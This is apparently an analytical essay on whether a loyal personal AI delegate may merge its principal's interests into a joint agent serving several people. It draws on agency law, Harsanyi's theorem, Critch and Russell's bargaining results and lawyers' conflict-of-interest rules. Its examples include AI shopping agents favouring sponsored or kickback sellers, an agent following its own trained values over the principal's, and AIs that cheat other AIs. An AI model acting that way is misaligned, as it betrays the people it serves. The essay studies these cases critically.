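# Whether a loyal AI agent may merge its principal's interests into a joint agent

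## Personal AI delegates and the duty of loyalty

A personal AI delegate is an AI system that acts for one person, its principal. The principal sets the goals, and the delegate has wide discretion over how to pursue them. It deals with other people and their software, and commits her to bookings, purchases and perhaps one day a job. Once many people have such delegates, some of them could gain from a merger, in which a single joint agent replaces two or more delegates and pursues a weighted combination of their principals' interests. The joint agent might get each person more than her own delegate could by bargaining. But it would no longer work for her alone, and working for one person alone is close to what lawyers mean by loyalty. Whether a loyal delegate may take part in a merger therefore depends on what loyalty requires, a question lawyers have long had to settle for human agents.

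### From the agents of 2026 to stronger delegates

Early versions of the personal delegate reached consumers in the autumn of 2026. Meta launched Muse in the United States on 8 September, claiming that it can open a browser, fill out forms and negotiate for its user (Ortutay, *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*, 2026). OpenAI followed on 29 September with Dots, which have their own cloud computer and browser and can pass part of a job to sub-agents (Shivam, *OpenAI DevDay 2026*, 2026). Anthropic introduced Claude Duet on 21 October, and Google has a similar product, Gemini Spark. *Your eDiscovery Playbook Should Account For Employees' AI Agents* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, describes this type of agent as running in the provider's cloud and connecting to the user's email, calendar, messaging and payment accounts. It checks these accounts through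 the day, remembers what it finds and acts on it, usually asking for the user's approval before it sends a message or pays for something.

These products can't commit anyone to much. Duet may not trade stocks or move money between accounts, even if the user approves, according to the Indian Express article *What is Claude Duet, Anthropic’s personal AI agent*. Muse does bargain on a small scale. Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, has said that it lowered one cable bill by $85 a month.

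The question of merger concerns a stronger delegate, closer to the one that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, promised in an essay quoted by Ortutay: an agent "that understands you, your goals, and everything you care about". Such a delegate would know its principal's priorities well enough to trade one against another. It would bargain with other people's delegates for days without asking her about each step, and it could bind her to the result. A product that asks for approval before each payment leaves the decision with the user, whereas a principal whose delegate has merged has handed many later decisions to an agent that also answers to other people.

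### What an agent owes

The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, summarises the common law of agency in its *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), which courts widely treat as authoritative. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, quote its definition of agency as the fiduciary relationship that arises when a principal shows that she wants someone to act on her behalf and subject to her control, and that person agrees. If a woman going abroad asks a friend to sell her car and he agrees, he becomes her agent. A fiduciary is anyone the law obliges to use power over another person's affairs loyally for that person. A trustee who invests a child's inheritance must invest it for the child.

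Instructions never cover every situation, and much of agency law deals with the situations they leave out. In an example from Riedl and Desai, a principal tells her agent to send a document overnight, for at most $100, so that it arrives by ten in the morning. The agent finds a courier at $95 and the post office at $75. If the post has been unreliable lately, he may reasonably pick the courier. If he spends $150, he has exceeded his authority and may have to cover the extra $50 himself. Such limits define the agent's permitted options, and the duty of loyalty governs which of them he should take and for whose sake. According to a comment in the Restatement, this duty means the principal need not spell out everything the agent can and cannot do. So a principal does not permit a merger just by never mentioning one.

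Two rules make up most of the duty of loyalty. One is the no-profit rule, which bars an agent from using his position to gain something for himself without the principal's consent. Riedl and Desai give the example of an agent who has $10,000 to buy 100 widgets, finds them for $9,000, bills his principal for the full $10,000 and keeps the difference. He has broken the rule even though she got the widgets at the price she expected to pay.

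The no-conflict rule forbids an agent to act where his own interest, or a duty to somebody else, conflicts with his principal's interest. Riedl and Desai illustrate self-interest with a shopping agent whose user wants an item for less than $500. The agent finds it at $425 and at $450, and buys at $450 because the company behind the agent has a deal with the more expensive seller. Duties conflict when two collectors each hire one man to bid on the same painting. Even if he is honest and takes no bribe, he cannot do his best for both.

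A merger puts the joint agent in the position of that bidder, since it has duties to several people whose interests partly conflict. *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, by Cheong, Hua and colleagues, summarizes the Restatement as requiring a human agent who serves several principals to have the informed consent of all of them.

A delegate probably could not justify a merger just by showing that it made its principal better off. *Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026), a policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), gives the example of a lawyer who uses what he has learned from one client to benefit another. He breaches the duty of loyalty whether or not the first client suffers any harm. If the same strict rule applied to delegates, proof that everyone gained from a merger would be relevant to the damages but not to whether the delegate had breached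 its duty.

### Consent to a conflict

An agent does not breach either rule if the principal validly consents. Under the general test in § 8.06(1)(a) of the Restatement, the agent must obtain that consent in good faith, disclose all material facts and otherwise deal fairly with the principal. Material facts are those that he knows, has reason to know or should know would reasonably affect her judgment. He need not disclose facts that she has made clear she already knows or does not wish to know. A further clause limits how broad the consent may be.

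Suppose the widget buyer owns 100 widgets and offers to sell them to his principal for $10,000. He tells her that they are his and that a dealer across town asks $9,000, but she chooses his because they can arrive tomorrow. Her consent is valid. If he tells her that he owns the widgets but doesn't mention the dealer, her consent is invalid for lack of disclosure. If he tells her everything but invents a deadline to rush her, there is a problem with both fair dealing and good faith.

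The words "should know" could require an AI delegate to disclose a great deal. A human agent knows a few things about a deal that his principal does not, and he can tell her in a phone call. A delegate that has compared thousands of possible mergers might have reason to know far more than any person could read. Both the principal and the provider would then be tempted to use the exception for a principal who would rather not know.

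### Where the law leaves AI delegates

None of these duties binds an AI delegate today. In law, software is an instrument of the person who uses it. It has no legal personality and, as Genasci Smith and colleagues point out, no assets from which to pay a judgment. They also doubt that the common law would place the duty on the provider, because an agency relationship requires the principal to directly control the agent's actions. Cheong and colleagues argue that agency law also assumes one principal and one agent, whereas a model trainer, a host, an application developer and the user all shape what an AI agent does, and none of them alone fits the legal role of agent.

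A provider could still accept a duty of loyalty by contract. Greenwood (2026), in *Loyal Agent Evals*, surveyed the consumer terms of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok on 19 April 2026 and found that no provider had done so. All four companies left the risk with the user by warning against relying on the output for professional advice, disclaiming warranties and capping their liability. OpenAI's agreement for business customers also states that the parties are not each other's agents, but its consumer terms lack that sentence. The survey covers general assistants and predates Muse, Dots and Duet, so the terms for always-on agents may differ. Arnold & Porter nevertheless expect that a personal agent will almost always be a consumer product on consumer terms.

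Greenwood thinks providers chose this arrangement and could choose differently. Companies that sell software to law firms often agree to act as the firm's confidential agent within set limits, because otherwise the lawyers might lose legal privilege over what they type into the software. He proposes that providers of AI agents accept specific duties in the same way, and he has written a model contract and an accompanying test. Under that contract, GPT-4o mini, a small model that OpenAI released in 2024, satisfied an AI judge in 33 of 40 consumer scenarios. Only two of the 40 included anything for the conflict-of-interest scorer to assess, so the result is weak evidence about loyalty.

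Genasci Smith and colleagues want a statute. They ask Congress to place a duty of loyalty on developers, who train the model, and on deployers, who run the agent for users, with at least these obligations:

- to disclose commercial relationships, such as referral fees, that could influence the agent's decisions;
- not to steer users towards the company's own products or partners in ways that materially undermine their interests;
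- to use data from the agent's work only to carry out the user's instructions, unless she gives informed consent to something else;
- to obtain the user's affirmative consent before certain high-stakes actions or in sensitive fields such as finance.

The duty would cover only the task the user has delegated. The brief models it on the American pension statute of 1974, under which a company is a fiduciary only to the extent that it performs certain functions. The brief proposes starting with sectors such as healthcare and finance. It also discusses the AI AGENT Act, a Senate discussion draft with its own anti-disloyalty clause.

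The proposal is aimed mainly at the provider's interests, which can include fees. International Business Times reports in *Meta Takes Muse AI Agent to 200 Million Small Businesses* that Zuckerberg said Meta expects to profit from Muse by "taking a small fee from transactions". Another Meta executive, Dina Powell McCormick, said the company was considering a fee when Muse saves the user money. A fee on savings rises with the user's gain, but Meta can earn a transaction fee even on a purchase the user would have done better to skip. Cheong and colleagues cite an experiment by Wu and colleagues (2026) on 23 language models, most of which recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents.

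The brief offers much less guidance on conflicts between two users. The consent requirement would apply to a merger of two people's investment delegates if Congress counted that as a high-stakes action, and the limit on data would restrict what each delegate could reveal about its principal. Neither rule settles how far a joint agent may favour one user over the other. The no-profit rule is also relevant here, because a provider that earned fees on whatever a joint agent arranged would have its own reason to encourage mergers.

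### Loyalty as an aim of its own

Whatever the law requires, a provider can try to build a loyal delegate, and Riedl and Desai argue that this takes more than current training aims for. Companies have largely settled on training their models to be helpful, honest and harmless. Judged by helpfulness and harmlessness alone, the $450 purchase described earlier looks fine, because the user asked for an item under $500 and got it, and the agent did no apparent harm. But she is $25 worse off than she needed to be, and she will probably never find out.

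In a second example from their paper, which involves no kickback, an agent passes over the cheapest seller of a phonograph because a more expensive one has promised to help end animal cruelty, a cause that fits the values from the agent's training. The principal pays extra for a good cause that she did not choose. Riedl and Desai conclude that developers should train AI agents to be loyal to the principal, except where loyalty would mean breaking the law.

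Riedl and Desai's account of loyalty contains two ideas that have the same implications for shopping but different ones for a merger. In one passage, the agent must act only for the principal's benefit; in another, loyalty means "maximizing benefit to the principal above all else". Suppose a delegate working alone can get its principal a result worth 60 to her, while a joint agent would get her 70 but give a stranger's interests the same weight as hers. To maximise her benefit, the delegate must join, but if it may act only for her, it must refuse or at least ask her. The disagreement over mergers begins with this case, which Riedl and Desai do not discuss.

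Cheong and colleagues would object that a principal cannot get undivided loyalty anyway, since training objectives, provider policies and instructions that the user never sees already divide it. This fairly describes current systems. If it stays true, the principal is choosing between a delegate with somewhat divided loyalty and a joint agent whose loyalty is more divided. But she never agreed to the provider's influence on her delegate, and it would be odd to treat that influence as permission to divide the delegate's loyalty further without her approval.

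### Three questions about a merger

A merger may require the principal's explicit consent because it changes whom the agent works for, which is a bigger decision than, for example, which courier to use. However, a delegate told to manage its principal's affairs as it thinks best might take that instruction as permission to merge.

Merging could betray the principal's particular goals. People want specific things, such as keeping a family house or seeing a rival lose, often for reasons unrelated to their total welfare. A joint agent treats each such goal as one item in a weighted sum, so it may give up her house if someone else gains enough from it. Her own delegate might also sell the house, but only for something she valued more.

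It is also unclear whether the principal's consent can be informed. The material facts would include how much weight she would have in the joint agent's choices, what the other principals want (which they may wish to keep private), what alternative she has if she declines, and how the joint agent will act in situations nobody has yet imagined.

Scholars have written little on these questions for AI delegates that merge; work on loyal AI agents has concentrated on conflicts between user and provider. For human agents, courts and legislatures have made rules on similar questions in at least nine settings. Five of these are lawyers with two clients, trustees with a stake of their own, brokers who act for both sides of a sale, agents who delegate their authority, and people who consent in advance. The other four are class actions, company mergers by majority vote, offers that punish refusal,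 and people who cannot consent. The rules rest on facts about human agents, such as how much one person can disclose to another and what an agent stands to lose in court, so how far each rule applies to an AI delegate depends on whether the same facts hold for it.

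## What a merger of two AI delegates does

### A third AI in place of two

The idea that AIs might merge is much older than Muse or Duet. Wei Dai's mailing-list post *trade or merge?* (2008) began with two companies that want to cooperate. If they trade, they have to haggle and enforce their contracts, and they miss some good deals because each knows things the other doesn't. If they merge, some of these problems disappear, but agency costs rise because managers and staff have their own aims and the owners must keep watching them.

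Dai argued that AIs could merge without the lasting agency costs. Two AIs would build a third to maximise a weighted average of their utility functions, which give every possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes the AI prefers. Each would check during construction that the new AI will pursue the agreed average, and then both would transfer all their information and physical assets to it. They would need to check only once, because an AI that pursues exactly the agreed average has no private aims to watch for. Dai also thought it much easier to verify a new AI under construction than to prove what code an existing one is running.

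If he was right, any society of AIs might merge voluntarily until only one was left. AIs that can't merge but can rewrite themselves might instead all adopt the same combined utility function, with a trusted third party verifying the deal. In a later post, *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, Dai (2019) listed costs that arise inside a company because people want different things, such as monitoring and costly signalling. He expected nearly all these costs to vanish in a company whose workers were all AIs loyal to its chief executive.

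Later writers named this kind of deal a values handshake. In the standard example, two superintelligent AIs would otherwise fight, and both know that one has a 60% chance of winning. To avoid using resources on a war, they replace themselves with a single AI that gives the stronger one's goals 60% of the weight. Delegates for two private people would have to bargain over the weights instead.

Much depends on that check, because a failure would be hard to correct once the original AIs have handed over everything they had. *Your left brain doesn’t trade with your right*, an online essay, similarly argues that advanced AIs would have little reason to stay separate and trade. One commenter asked how the AIs would verify each other's commitments, since an AI that has learned to cheat people can also cheat other AIs. Another compared taking over a second model's parameters to importing somebody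 else's software library, which takes a lot of work to integrate and may contain harmful code.

Dai's AIs merge on their own behalf, but a delegate acts for a principal and has only a model of what she wants. Even a perfect check of the joint agent could establish only that it maximises the average of the two delegates' models. If one delegate has misread its principal, the joint agent inherits the mistake, and that principal still has to monitor an agent with discretion over her affairs. Some of the agency costs that Dai hoped to remove would therefore remain between the principal and the joint agent.

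### Model merging today

No existing AI system merges in Dai's sense. Engineers use "model merging" to mean combining the parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) of several neural networks into one network without further training. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, attribute its success mainly to the networks' descent from the same pretrained model, since such networks tend to stay similar enough for an average of their parameters to work. Engineers usually merge models to combine skills, but they also do it to adjust a model's preferences. Averaging two networks' parameters does not necessarily produce a network that pursues the average of two people's interests, and it does not transfer anyone's assets.

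Nearly all the successful methods need that shared starting point, as Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) note in *Can Heterogeneous Language Models Be Fused?* They developed a way to transfer skills between model families and tested it by transferring skills from Alibaba's Qwen models to Meta's Llama models. On tasks such as finding names and relationships in a text, the resulting model scored 71.4 on average, compared with 78.4 for Llama models trained directly on each task. Delegates from rival providers could avoid this problem, since the third AI can be a new system. But someone would have to give it exactly the agreed goal and let both sides confirm that it has that goal, and engineers can't yet do either reliably with a neural network.

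Theorists have made more progress with agents that already share the same goals. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) gives an example in which two agents each choose an action to maximise the same utility function, and a single agent that chooses both actions can stand in for the pair. This resembles the deal between AIs that rewrite themselves. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) still describes combining several models with different biases into one coherent agent as a theoretical challenge.

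### Ana's wetland and Ben's harbour

Suppose Ana wants to keep a wetland and Ben wants to build a harbour there. Without a deal, they fight each other through years of planning hearings, and each ends up with a utility of 40. An ordinary contract between their delegates gives each of them 55. It allows a small harbour, on terms that both sides can write down and check. A joint agent knows both people's priorities and controls both budgets, so it can reach four other outcomes, with Ana's utility first and Ben's second:

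- (90, 40): the whole wetland stays, and Ben gets a few berths at an existing port;
- (75, 75): a harbour takes one corner, and the rest becomes a permanent reserve;
- (60, 85): the harbour is larger and the reserve smaller;
- (40, 90): the full harbour goes ahead, and Ana gets a small marsh elsewhere.

The joint agent gives each outcome x a score J(x) and picks the highest:

J(x) = a × A(x) + b × B(x)

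Here A(x) is Ana's utility from the outcome and B(x) is Ben's. The weights a and b are at least zero and add up to 1.

| Outcome (Ana, Ben) | Score with weights 0.5 and 0.5 | Score with weights 0.3 and 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| (90, 40) | 65 | 55 |
| (75, 75) | **75** | 75 |
| (60, 85) | 72.5 | **77.5** |
| (40, 90) | 65 | 75 |

With equal weights, the joint agent chooses (75, 75). With weights of 0.3 for Ana and 0.7 for Ben, it chooses (60, 85), which is still better for Ana than the contract. The choice changes only when her weight crosses 0.2, 0.4 or 0.7, so raising it from 0.41 to 0.69 makes no difference to her, but lowering it from 0.41 to 0.39 leaves her 15 worse off. Below 0.2, the joint agent builds the full harbour and Ana is back at 40, so her delegate should have signed the contract.

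The contract does worse than the joint agent here for the reasons Dai gave. Ben's delegate won't reveal how badly he needs deep water, and neither side can write terms for every storm or change in shipping. But delegates good enough to merge might also be good at writing contracts. If they could get each person 70 by contract, the merger's advantage would shrink to 5 points each, and Ana could keep an agent of her own.

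The effect of a weight also depends on the scale of the utilities. If Ana's delegate tripled all her utilities and the weights stayed equal, the joint agent would switch to (90, 40). So Ana could know that she has half the weight without knowing how much the joint agent will do for her.

### Harsanyi's theorem

There is a mathematical argument for using a weighted sum. The economist John Harsanyi published it in 1955 as a theorem about social welfare, and Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, restate it for philosophers. It concerns prospects, which are chances of various outcomes. Applied to a merger, it requires each principal's ranking of prospects, and the joint agent's own ranking, to satisfy four axioms:

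- Completeness: of any two prospects, one is at least as good as the other.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: mixing the same chance of some third prospect into both options doesn't change which is better.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B better than C, then a high enough chance of A, with C otherwise, is better than B, and a low enough chance is worse than B.

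The theorem also requires the joint agent to rank one prospect at least as high as another if it is at least as good for everyone, and higher if it is also better for someone. Everyone must also use the same probabilities. Under these conditions, the joint agent's ranking must match a weighted sum of the principals' utilities.

A simplified version of their proof shows why the joint agent adds utilities. Ana likes apples, Ben likes strawberries, and getting nothing counts as zero for both. In one lottery, a coin toss decides whether both get their fruit or neither does. In another, it decides which of them gets fruit while the other gets nothing. Each person has an even chance of fruit either way, so both are indifferent, and the joint agent must rank the lotteries equally. Half the value of "both get fruit" therefore equals half the value of "only Ana does" plus half the value of "only Ben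 does". Doubling both sides shows that the value of both getting fruit is the sum of the two separate values. When only Ana's outcome varies, the joint agent must follow her ranking, so her part of the sum is her utility multiplied by a constant, which is her weight.

Rules other than the weighted sum can make everyone worse off. *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, a forum post about an AI that serves all of humanity, uses this to argue for the weighted sum. Suppose Ana and Ben could choose only between their contract and a coin toss between (90, 40) and (40, 90). An agent that always protects whoever ends up worse off would choose the contract, because the lowest utility under the contract is 55 and the toss leaves someone at 40. But Ana and Ben would both prefer the toss, because each expects 65 from it.

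Some philosophers would still defend the contract. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk report that these philosophers accept the agreement condition when outcomes are certain but reject it for risky prospects, because someone will in fact lose. Others reject Independence. The theorem also doesn't determine the weights, so it gives Ana no reason to accept a weight of 0.3 rather than 0.5.

### When the principals disagree about the facts

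If Ana and Ben disagree about what will happen as well as about what they want, fixed weights can leave both of them worse off by their own estimates, as Critch and Russell (2017) showed in *Servant of Many Masters*. In their example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each values half a cake at 20 and a whole one at 30. Alice is 90% sure the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. If the robot gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each of them expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, rather than the 20 from halving it. No robot that maximises a fixed weighted sum after seeing the cake can give both of them an expected 27.

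The same thing happens with the wetland. Suppose that Ana gives a wet season a probability of 0.9 and Ben gives it 0.1, that the weights start out equal, and that rain makes no difference to what either the wetland or the harbour is worth. Critch and Russell proved that a Pareto-optimal agent, one whose policy nobody can improve for one principal without making it worse for another, must do two things. It judges each principal's prospects by that principal's own beliefs. It also shifts weight towards whoever better predicted what it has observed:

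new a = (a × p) / (a × p + b × q)

In this formula, p is the probability Ana gave in advance to what the agent later observed, and q is the probability Ben gave. After a wet season, Ana's share is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Ben's is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, so the new weights are 0.9 and 0.1. The outcome (90, 40) now scores 85 and (75, 75) still scores 75, so the joint agent leaves the whole wetland alone. After a dry season, the weights reverse and it builds the full harbour. Beforehand, Ana expects 0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × 40 = 85, and so does Ben. Yet one of them will end up with 40, which is what that person would have had with no deal.

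Dai's post ends with a different rule, under which the merged AI averages the two sets of beliefs as well as the two utility functions. With that rule, the joint agent here would choose (75, 75) in either season. Harsanyi's fixed weights are the special case in which the principals share their beliefs.

In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, a companion paper about two parties who build a machine together, Critch (2017) describes the shift as settling a bet. He writes that the parties must agree to the bet or pass up a deal that both would prefer. Small disagreements can also change the joint agent's choice. Suppose Ana gives each season a 0.55 chance of being wet and Ben gives it 0.45, both treat the seasons as independent, and the joint agent decides after five of them. Five wet seasons would raise Ana's weight to about 0.73, enough to move the choice from (75, 75) to (90, 40).

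Such bets warrant caution because the two utilities add up to 130 after the bet, compared with 150 under (75, 75), whatever the real chance of rain. A forecaster who thought a wet season as likely as a dry one would expect Ana and Ben to get 65 each. They each expect an extra 10 points only because they disagree about the chance of rain, and at least one of them is badly wrong.

Both papers also assume that each party knows what the other believes and no longer wants to revise her own beliefs. But if Ben has studied the rainfall records and Ana hasn't, his estimate of 0.1 gives her evidence, and a loyal delegate should ask for his reasons before betting against him. Critch suggests that she might even give up some weight in exchange for what he knows. If the two delegates had the same data and relied on their own forecasts, they might agree about the weather and have nothing to bet on.

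### Whether a merger betrays a particular goal

Ana wants this wetland, and a high score won't console her if she loses it for a reason she would reject. Suppose first that she gives up one corner in return for permanent protection of the rest, and prefers this to the contract. It is hard to call this a betrayal, since her own delegate would have taken the same deal from Ben, and she would have lost part of the wetland under the contract too. A delegate working only for her also makes trade-offs. For example, money it spends on a lawyer for the hearings can't go towards her holiday. If giving up part of a goal were always disloyal, no loyal agent could settle a dispute.

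This reply works better for the merger as a whole than for the joint agent's later decisions, which may give up something of Ana's purely for Ben's benefit. With weights of 0.3 for Ana and 0.7 for Ben, the joint agent picks (60, 85) over (75, 75), which gives Ana 15 less and Ben 10 more. She may still think the merger a good bargain, since 60 is more than the contract's 55.

Later decisions could leave her with less than that. Suppose a shipping company makes an offer after the merger that would give Ana 30 and Ben 125. With equal weights the offer scores 77.5, so the joint agent accepts it, and Ana ends up worse off than if she had never dealt with Ben. Critch lists this among the limits of his result, since Pareto optimality doesn't depend on what each party would get without an agreement. Even a machine that served one party and ignored the other would be Pareto-optimal. The delegates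 could agree on a floor, for example that neither principal may fall below 55. That would rule out the shipping offer and the bet on the weather, but the delegates would have to add it themselves because a weighted sum doesn't include one.

A person may have goals she would never trade. Ana, for example, may have promised her dying father that nobody would build on the wetland, and no compensation would make her break that promise. Her preferences then violate Continuity. She prefers keeping the wetland and winning a million dollars to just keeping it, and she prefers just keeping it to losing it. Continuity implies that she would risk the wetland for the million if the risk were small enough, but she refuses any risk, even one in a billion. No ordinary utility function can therefore represent her preferences. If her delegate assigns the wetland a very large utility, the joint agent will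 still build on it once Ben's gain is large enough.

That would be a betrayal, and it would start with Ana's delegate, which treated the wetland as something to trade when she had refused to trade it. The delegates could forbid the joint agent to build on the wetland. Critch and Russell mention existing methods for agents that put one objective strictly before another. But a ban leaves only the outcome (90, 40), where Ben gets no more than he would without a deal, so he has no reason to merge. People also say "never" more often than they mean it. If Ana has never paid for a fire patrol, she already accepts some risk to the wetland to save money. Her delegate has to find out what she means, whether it merges or not.

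Refusing to trade is different from being unable to compare. Ana might not know whether a larger reserve on another river would make up for this one. *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences* (Danan, Gajdos and Tallon) extends the theorem to people who can't make such comparisons by giving each person a set of utility functions instead of one. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (Kurata and Nakamura, 2026) also derives weighted sums for groups in which some members reserve judgment. Neither result would help with the promise to her father, because under every utility function in such a set, enough of something else would still make up for losing the wetland.

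Ana can also lose the wetland through a bad forecast. If the season turns out dry, the joint agent builds the full harbour, although she got nothing she valued more in return and cares about the wetland as much as ever. In the joint agent's defence, she would have accepted the bet beforehand on her own beliefs. A delegate working only for her can also lose through a bad forecast, for example by selling her shares to pay for the hearings just before the price doubles.

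After such a mistake, though, Ana's own delegate would still work entirely for her, while the joint agent would give her a weight of 0.1 in every later decision, including those unrelated to the wetland or the weather, until new observations favoured her forecasts again. Critch and Russell's result holds only if the principals stay willing to honour the deal once its bets are settled. Ana would have strong reason to leave, and her ability to do so would depend on whether she could still revoke the joint agent's authority.

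It also matters whose forecast it was. If Ana had no opinion about the season and her delegate supplied the 0.9, she lost the wetland on a bet she didn't know she was making. Even if the forecast was her own, she may have formed it without knowing anything depended on it. A loyal delegate would at least have to tell her that the wetland was at stake, explain why Ben expected a dry season, and ask whether she still wanted to bet.

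## One lawyer for two clients

If Ana and Ben had asked one lawyer to represent them both in their dispute, her answer in the United States would depend on Rule 1.7 of the Model Rules of Professional Conduct. The American Bar Association (ABA) publishes the Model Rules, and the states adopt them with changes. Few professions have such detailed rules on when an agent may serve two people whose interests conflict, so the rules for lawyers are a good first test for a joint agent.

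### Rule 1.7 step by step

The American Bar Association's *Rule 1.7 Conflict of Interest* starts with a ban on concurrent conflicts of interest. A lawyer has such a conflict if representing one client will be directly adverse to another, or if there is a significant risk that her duties to someone else, or her own interests, will materially limit what she can do for a client. The official comments give the example of several people who ask one lawyer to set up a joint venture. She can't press for everything that any one of them might want, because she also owes loyalty to the others.

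Ana and Ben meet both definitions. They want the same land for different uses. Even after they agree on a plan, an agent working for both can't hold out for the whole wetland on Ana's behalf.

Under the American Bar Association's text, the lawyer may still act for both of them if:

- she reasonably believes that she can represent each of them competently and diligently;
- no law prohibits the representation;
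- neither client asserts a claim against the other, with her representing both, in the same litigation or other proceeding before a tribunal;
- each client gives informed consent, confirmed in writing.

According to a comment in the North Carolina State Bar's *Rule 1.7 Conflict of Interest*, which most states share, a lawyer asks for consent only after she has identified her clients, determined whether a conflict exists, and decided whether consent could cure it. The New Hampshire Judicial Branch's *Rule 1.7* adds a "harsh reality test". Under this test, the lawyer considers whether a disinterested colleague, looking back after the representation had gone wrong, would seriously question her decision to ask for consent. If so, she should not ask.

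Consent is informed only if the lawyer has explained the material risks and the reasonably available alternatives, according to the definition quoted in FindLaw's *Dealing With Conflicts In Joint Representation Of Defendants In Mass Tort Litigation*. For joint clients, the explanation must also cover the effects on loyalty, confidentiality and attorney-client privilege, according to the International Franchise Association's *Confidentiality Loyalty and Conflicts of Interest* (2026). So Ana's delegate would have to tell Ana about the ordinary contract worth 55 to her, even while recommending the merger. According to the comments, a written record is meant to impress on clients how serious the decision is. A tap on a phone would count as writing, but it would not have that effect on someone who routinely approves many other things the same way.

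### Mergers that consent could not cure

Ten people accused of serving as false electors in Georgia after the 2020 presidential election shared one lawyer, and all ten consented in writing. Law360's *Joint Representation Ethics Lessons From Ga. Electors Case* (2023) argues that their consent would not be enough if one of them accused another of a crime. No lawyer can diligently defend both the accuser and the accused. Lawyers call such a conflict non-consentable, meaning that the rules forbid the joint representation even if every client agrees to it.

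Ana and Ben have been opposing each other in planning hearings. Under the Model Rules, a planning board is a tribunal when it rules on an application much as a court would, so one lawyer probably could not argue both for Ben's permit and for Ana's objection to it. A merger would avoid this problem only if it ended the dispute, for example by having the joint agent file a single agreed plan.

The comments also bar a lawyer from acting for both sides of a negotiation when their interests are fundamentally antagonistic, or when contentious negotiations are about to start. She may act for clients together when their interests are broadly aligned, such as partners forming a business or heirs dividing an estate.

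Choosing the weights is a contentious negotiation. A small cut in Ana's weight can leave her much worse off, and no single lawyer could settle the weights for both her and Ben. Each would need a separate delegate to bargain over the weights, any floor and how to treat forecasts, and the joint agent could take over only after that. Dai's procedure follows the same order. A provider would be much harder to defend if it offered Ana and Ben a ready-made joint agent with weights it had picked itself.

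Diligence rules out further mergers. Ana would do worse with a weight below 0.2 than under the contract. Unless Ben had paid her to accept so little, her delegate could not reasonably believe the merger served her and should not ask for her consent. The same is true of any merger that would trade away her promise to her father. But if two neighbours' delegates merged only to buy electricity together, this problem would not arise, and the rule would let the neighbours consent.

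The rule restricts what Ana's lawyer can propose and carry out for both sides. As an adult, Ana may still take a bad deal, and she could sign an unfavourable contract with Ben after advice from someone who works only for her.

### Shared secrets

A lawyer with joint clients should tell them at the outset that she will share what each tells her with the other, and that she must withdraw if one wants to keep something material from the other. Each client is entitled to know anything that might affect her interests. If the clients later sue each other, neither can usually claim privilege against the other for what they told the lawyer. The International Franchise Association's *Ethics of Joint Representation* (2026) therefore recommends settling the rules on information and privilege before the work starts.

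This would remove some of the merger's advantage, which came partly from the joint agent knowing how badly Ben needed deep water. If Ana could ask the joint agent about Ben's need, she could leave the merger and use the answer at the next hearing. Ben's delegate would foresee this and either keep quiet about the need or exaggerate it.

The comments allow a narrow exception that suits the joint agent better. Properly informed clients may agree that the lawyer will keep certain things private, such as one client's trade secrets. Ana and Ben could agree that the joint agent may use both sets of secrets in its choices but reveal neither. However, under another comment, if one client refuses to allow a disclosure that the other needs for an informed decision, the lawyer can't ask the other for consent. Ana probably needs to know that Ben needs deep water, because it affects how often she will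 lose. A delegate might avoid this problem by simulating a thousand disputes and telling Ana only how she fared, if she had some way to check the simulation.

When joint clients fall out, their lawyer still remembers what they told her, and her duties to former clients stop her from using it against either of them. The operator of a joint agent could go further by deleting its memory and returning each person's data. But Ana would still know something about Ben from the plans she had already seen, and she might also learn about him from any model trained on the pooled data. The worst arrangement would be to give Ana a copy of the joint agent as her new delegate, because the copy would retain everything Ben had confided.

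### The English rules for two principals

English law reaches similar results through four rules that Lord Justice Millett set out in the Court of Appeal case *Bristol and West Building Society v Mothew* (1996). In 1988 a solicitor named Mothew acted for a couple buying a house in Romford for £73,000. As was usual, he also acted for the building society lending them £59,000. The society required that they borrow nothing else for the purchase, and Mothew confirmed that they were not borrowing more. He had known of an arrangement to secure £3,350 of old bank debt on the new house, but had forgotten it or failed to see that it mattered. The couple defaulted, and the house sold for a little under £53,000. Mothew admitted negligence. The society also accused him of breach of trust and fiduciary duty, hoping to recover its loss without having to show that it would have refused the loan had it known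 of the arrangement.

Millett's rules for a fiduciary with two principals were:

1. If their interests may conflict, he needs the informed consent of both.
2. He must act in good faith for each, and must not set out to help one at the other's expense.
3. He must serve each as faithfully as if he had no other principal. Millett called this the no-inhibition principle.
4. He must not get into an actual conflict, where he can't fulfil his duty to one without failing the other. If he does, he may have to stop acting for at least one of them and preferably both.

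Mothew had broken none of them. His mistake was unrelated to having a second client. *Mothew (T/a Stapley and Co) v Bristol and West Building Society*, a published summary, quotes Millett's remark that a servant who "loyally does his incompetent best" is not unfaithful.

Ana and Ben can satisfy the first rule by consenting, if their delegates tell them enough. The second is harder to apply. A joint agent that gives up something of Ana's for Ben's benefit helps him at her expense, though it does so to maximise an agreed total, not to harm her. A provider that secretly raised Ben's weight because he paid for a premium plan would clearly break the second rule.

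The no-inhibition principle is the hardest to meet, because a joint agent lets Ben's interests influence everything it does for Ana. A breach is at least easier to detect in software, because an auditor could rerun a decision with Ben's weight set to zero. If the joint agent still overlooked a flood report that mattered to Ana, it made a mistake like Mothew's. If it now noticed the report, its duty to Ben had inhibited it. This test would be too strict for the main decision. With Ben's weight at zero, the joint agent would choose (90, 40), but Ana's own delegate could never have obtained that without Ben's cooperation, so the fairer comparison is with the contract.

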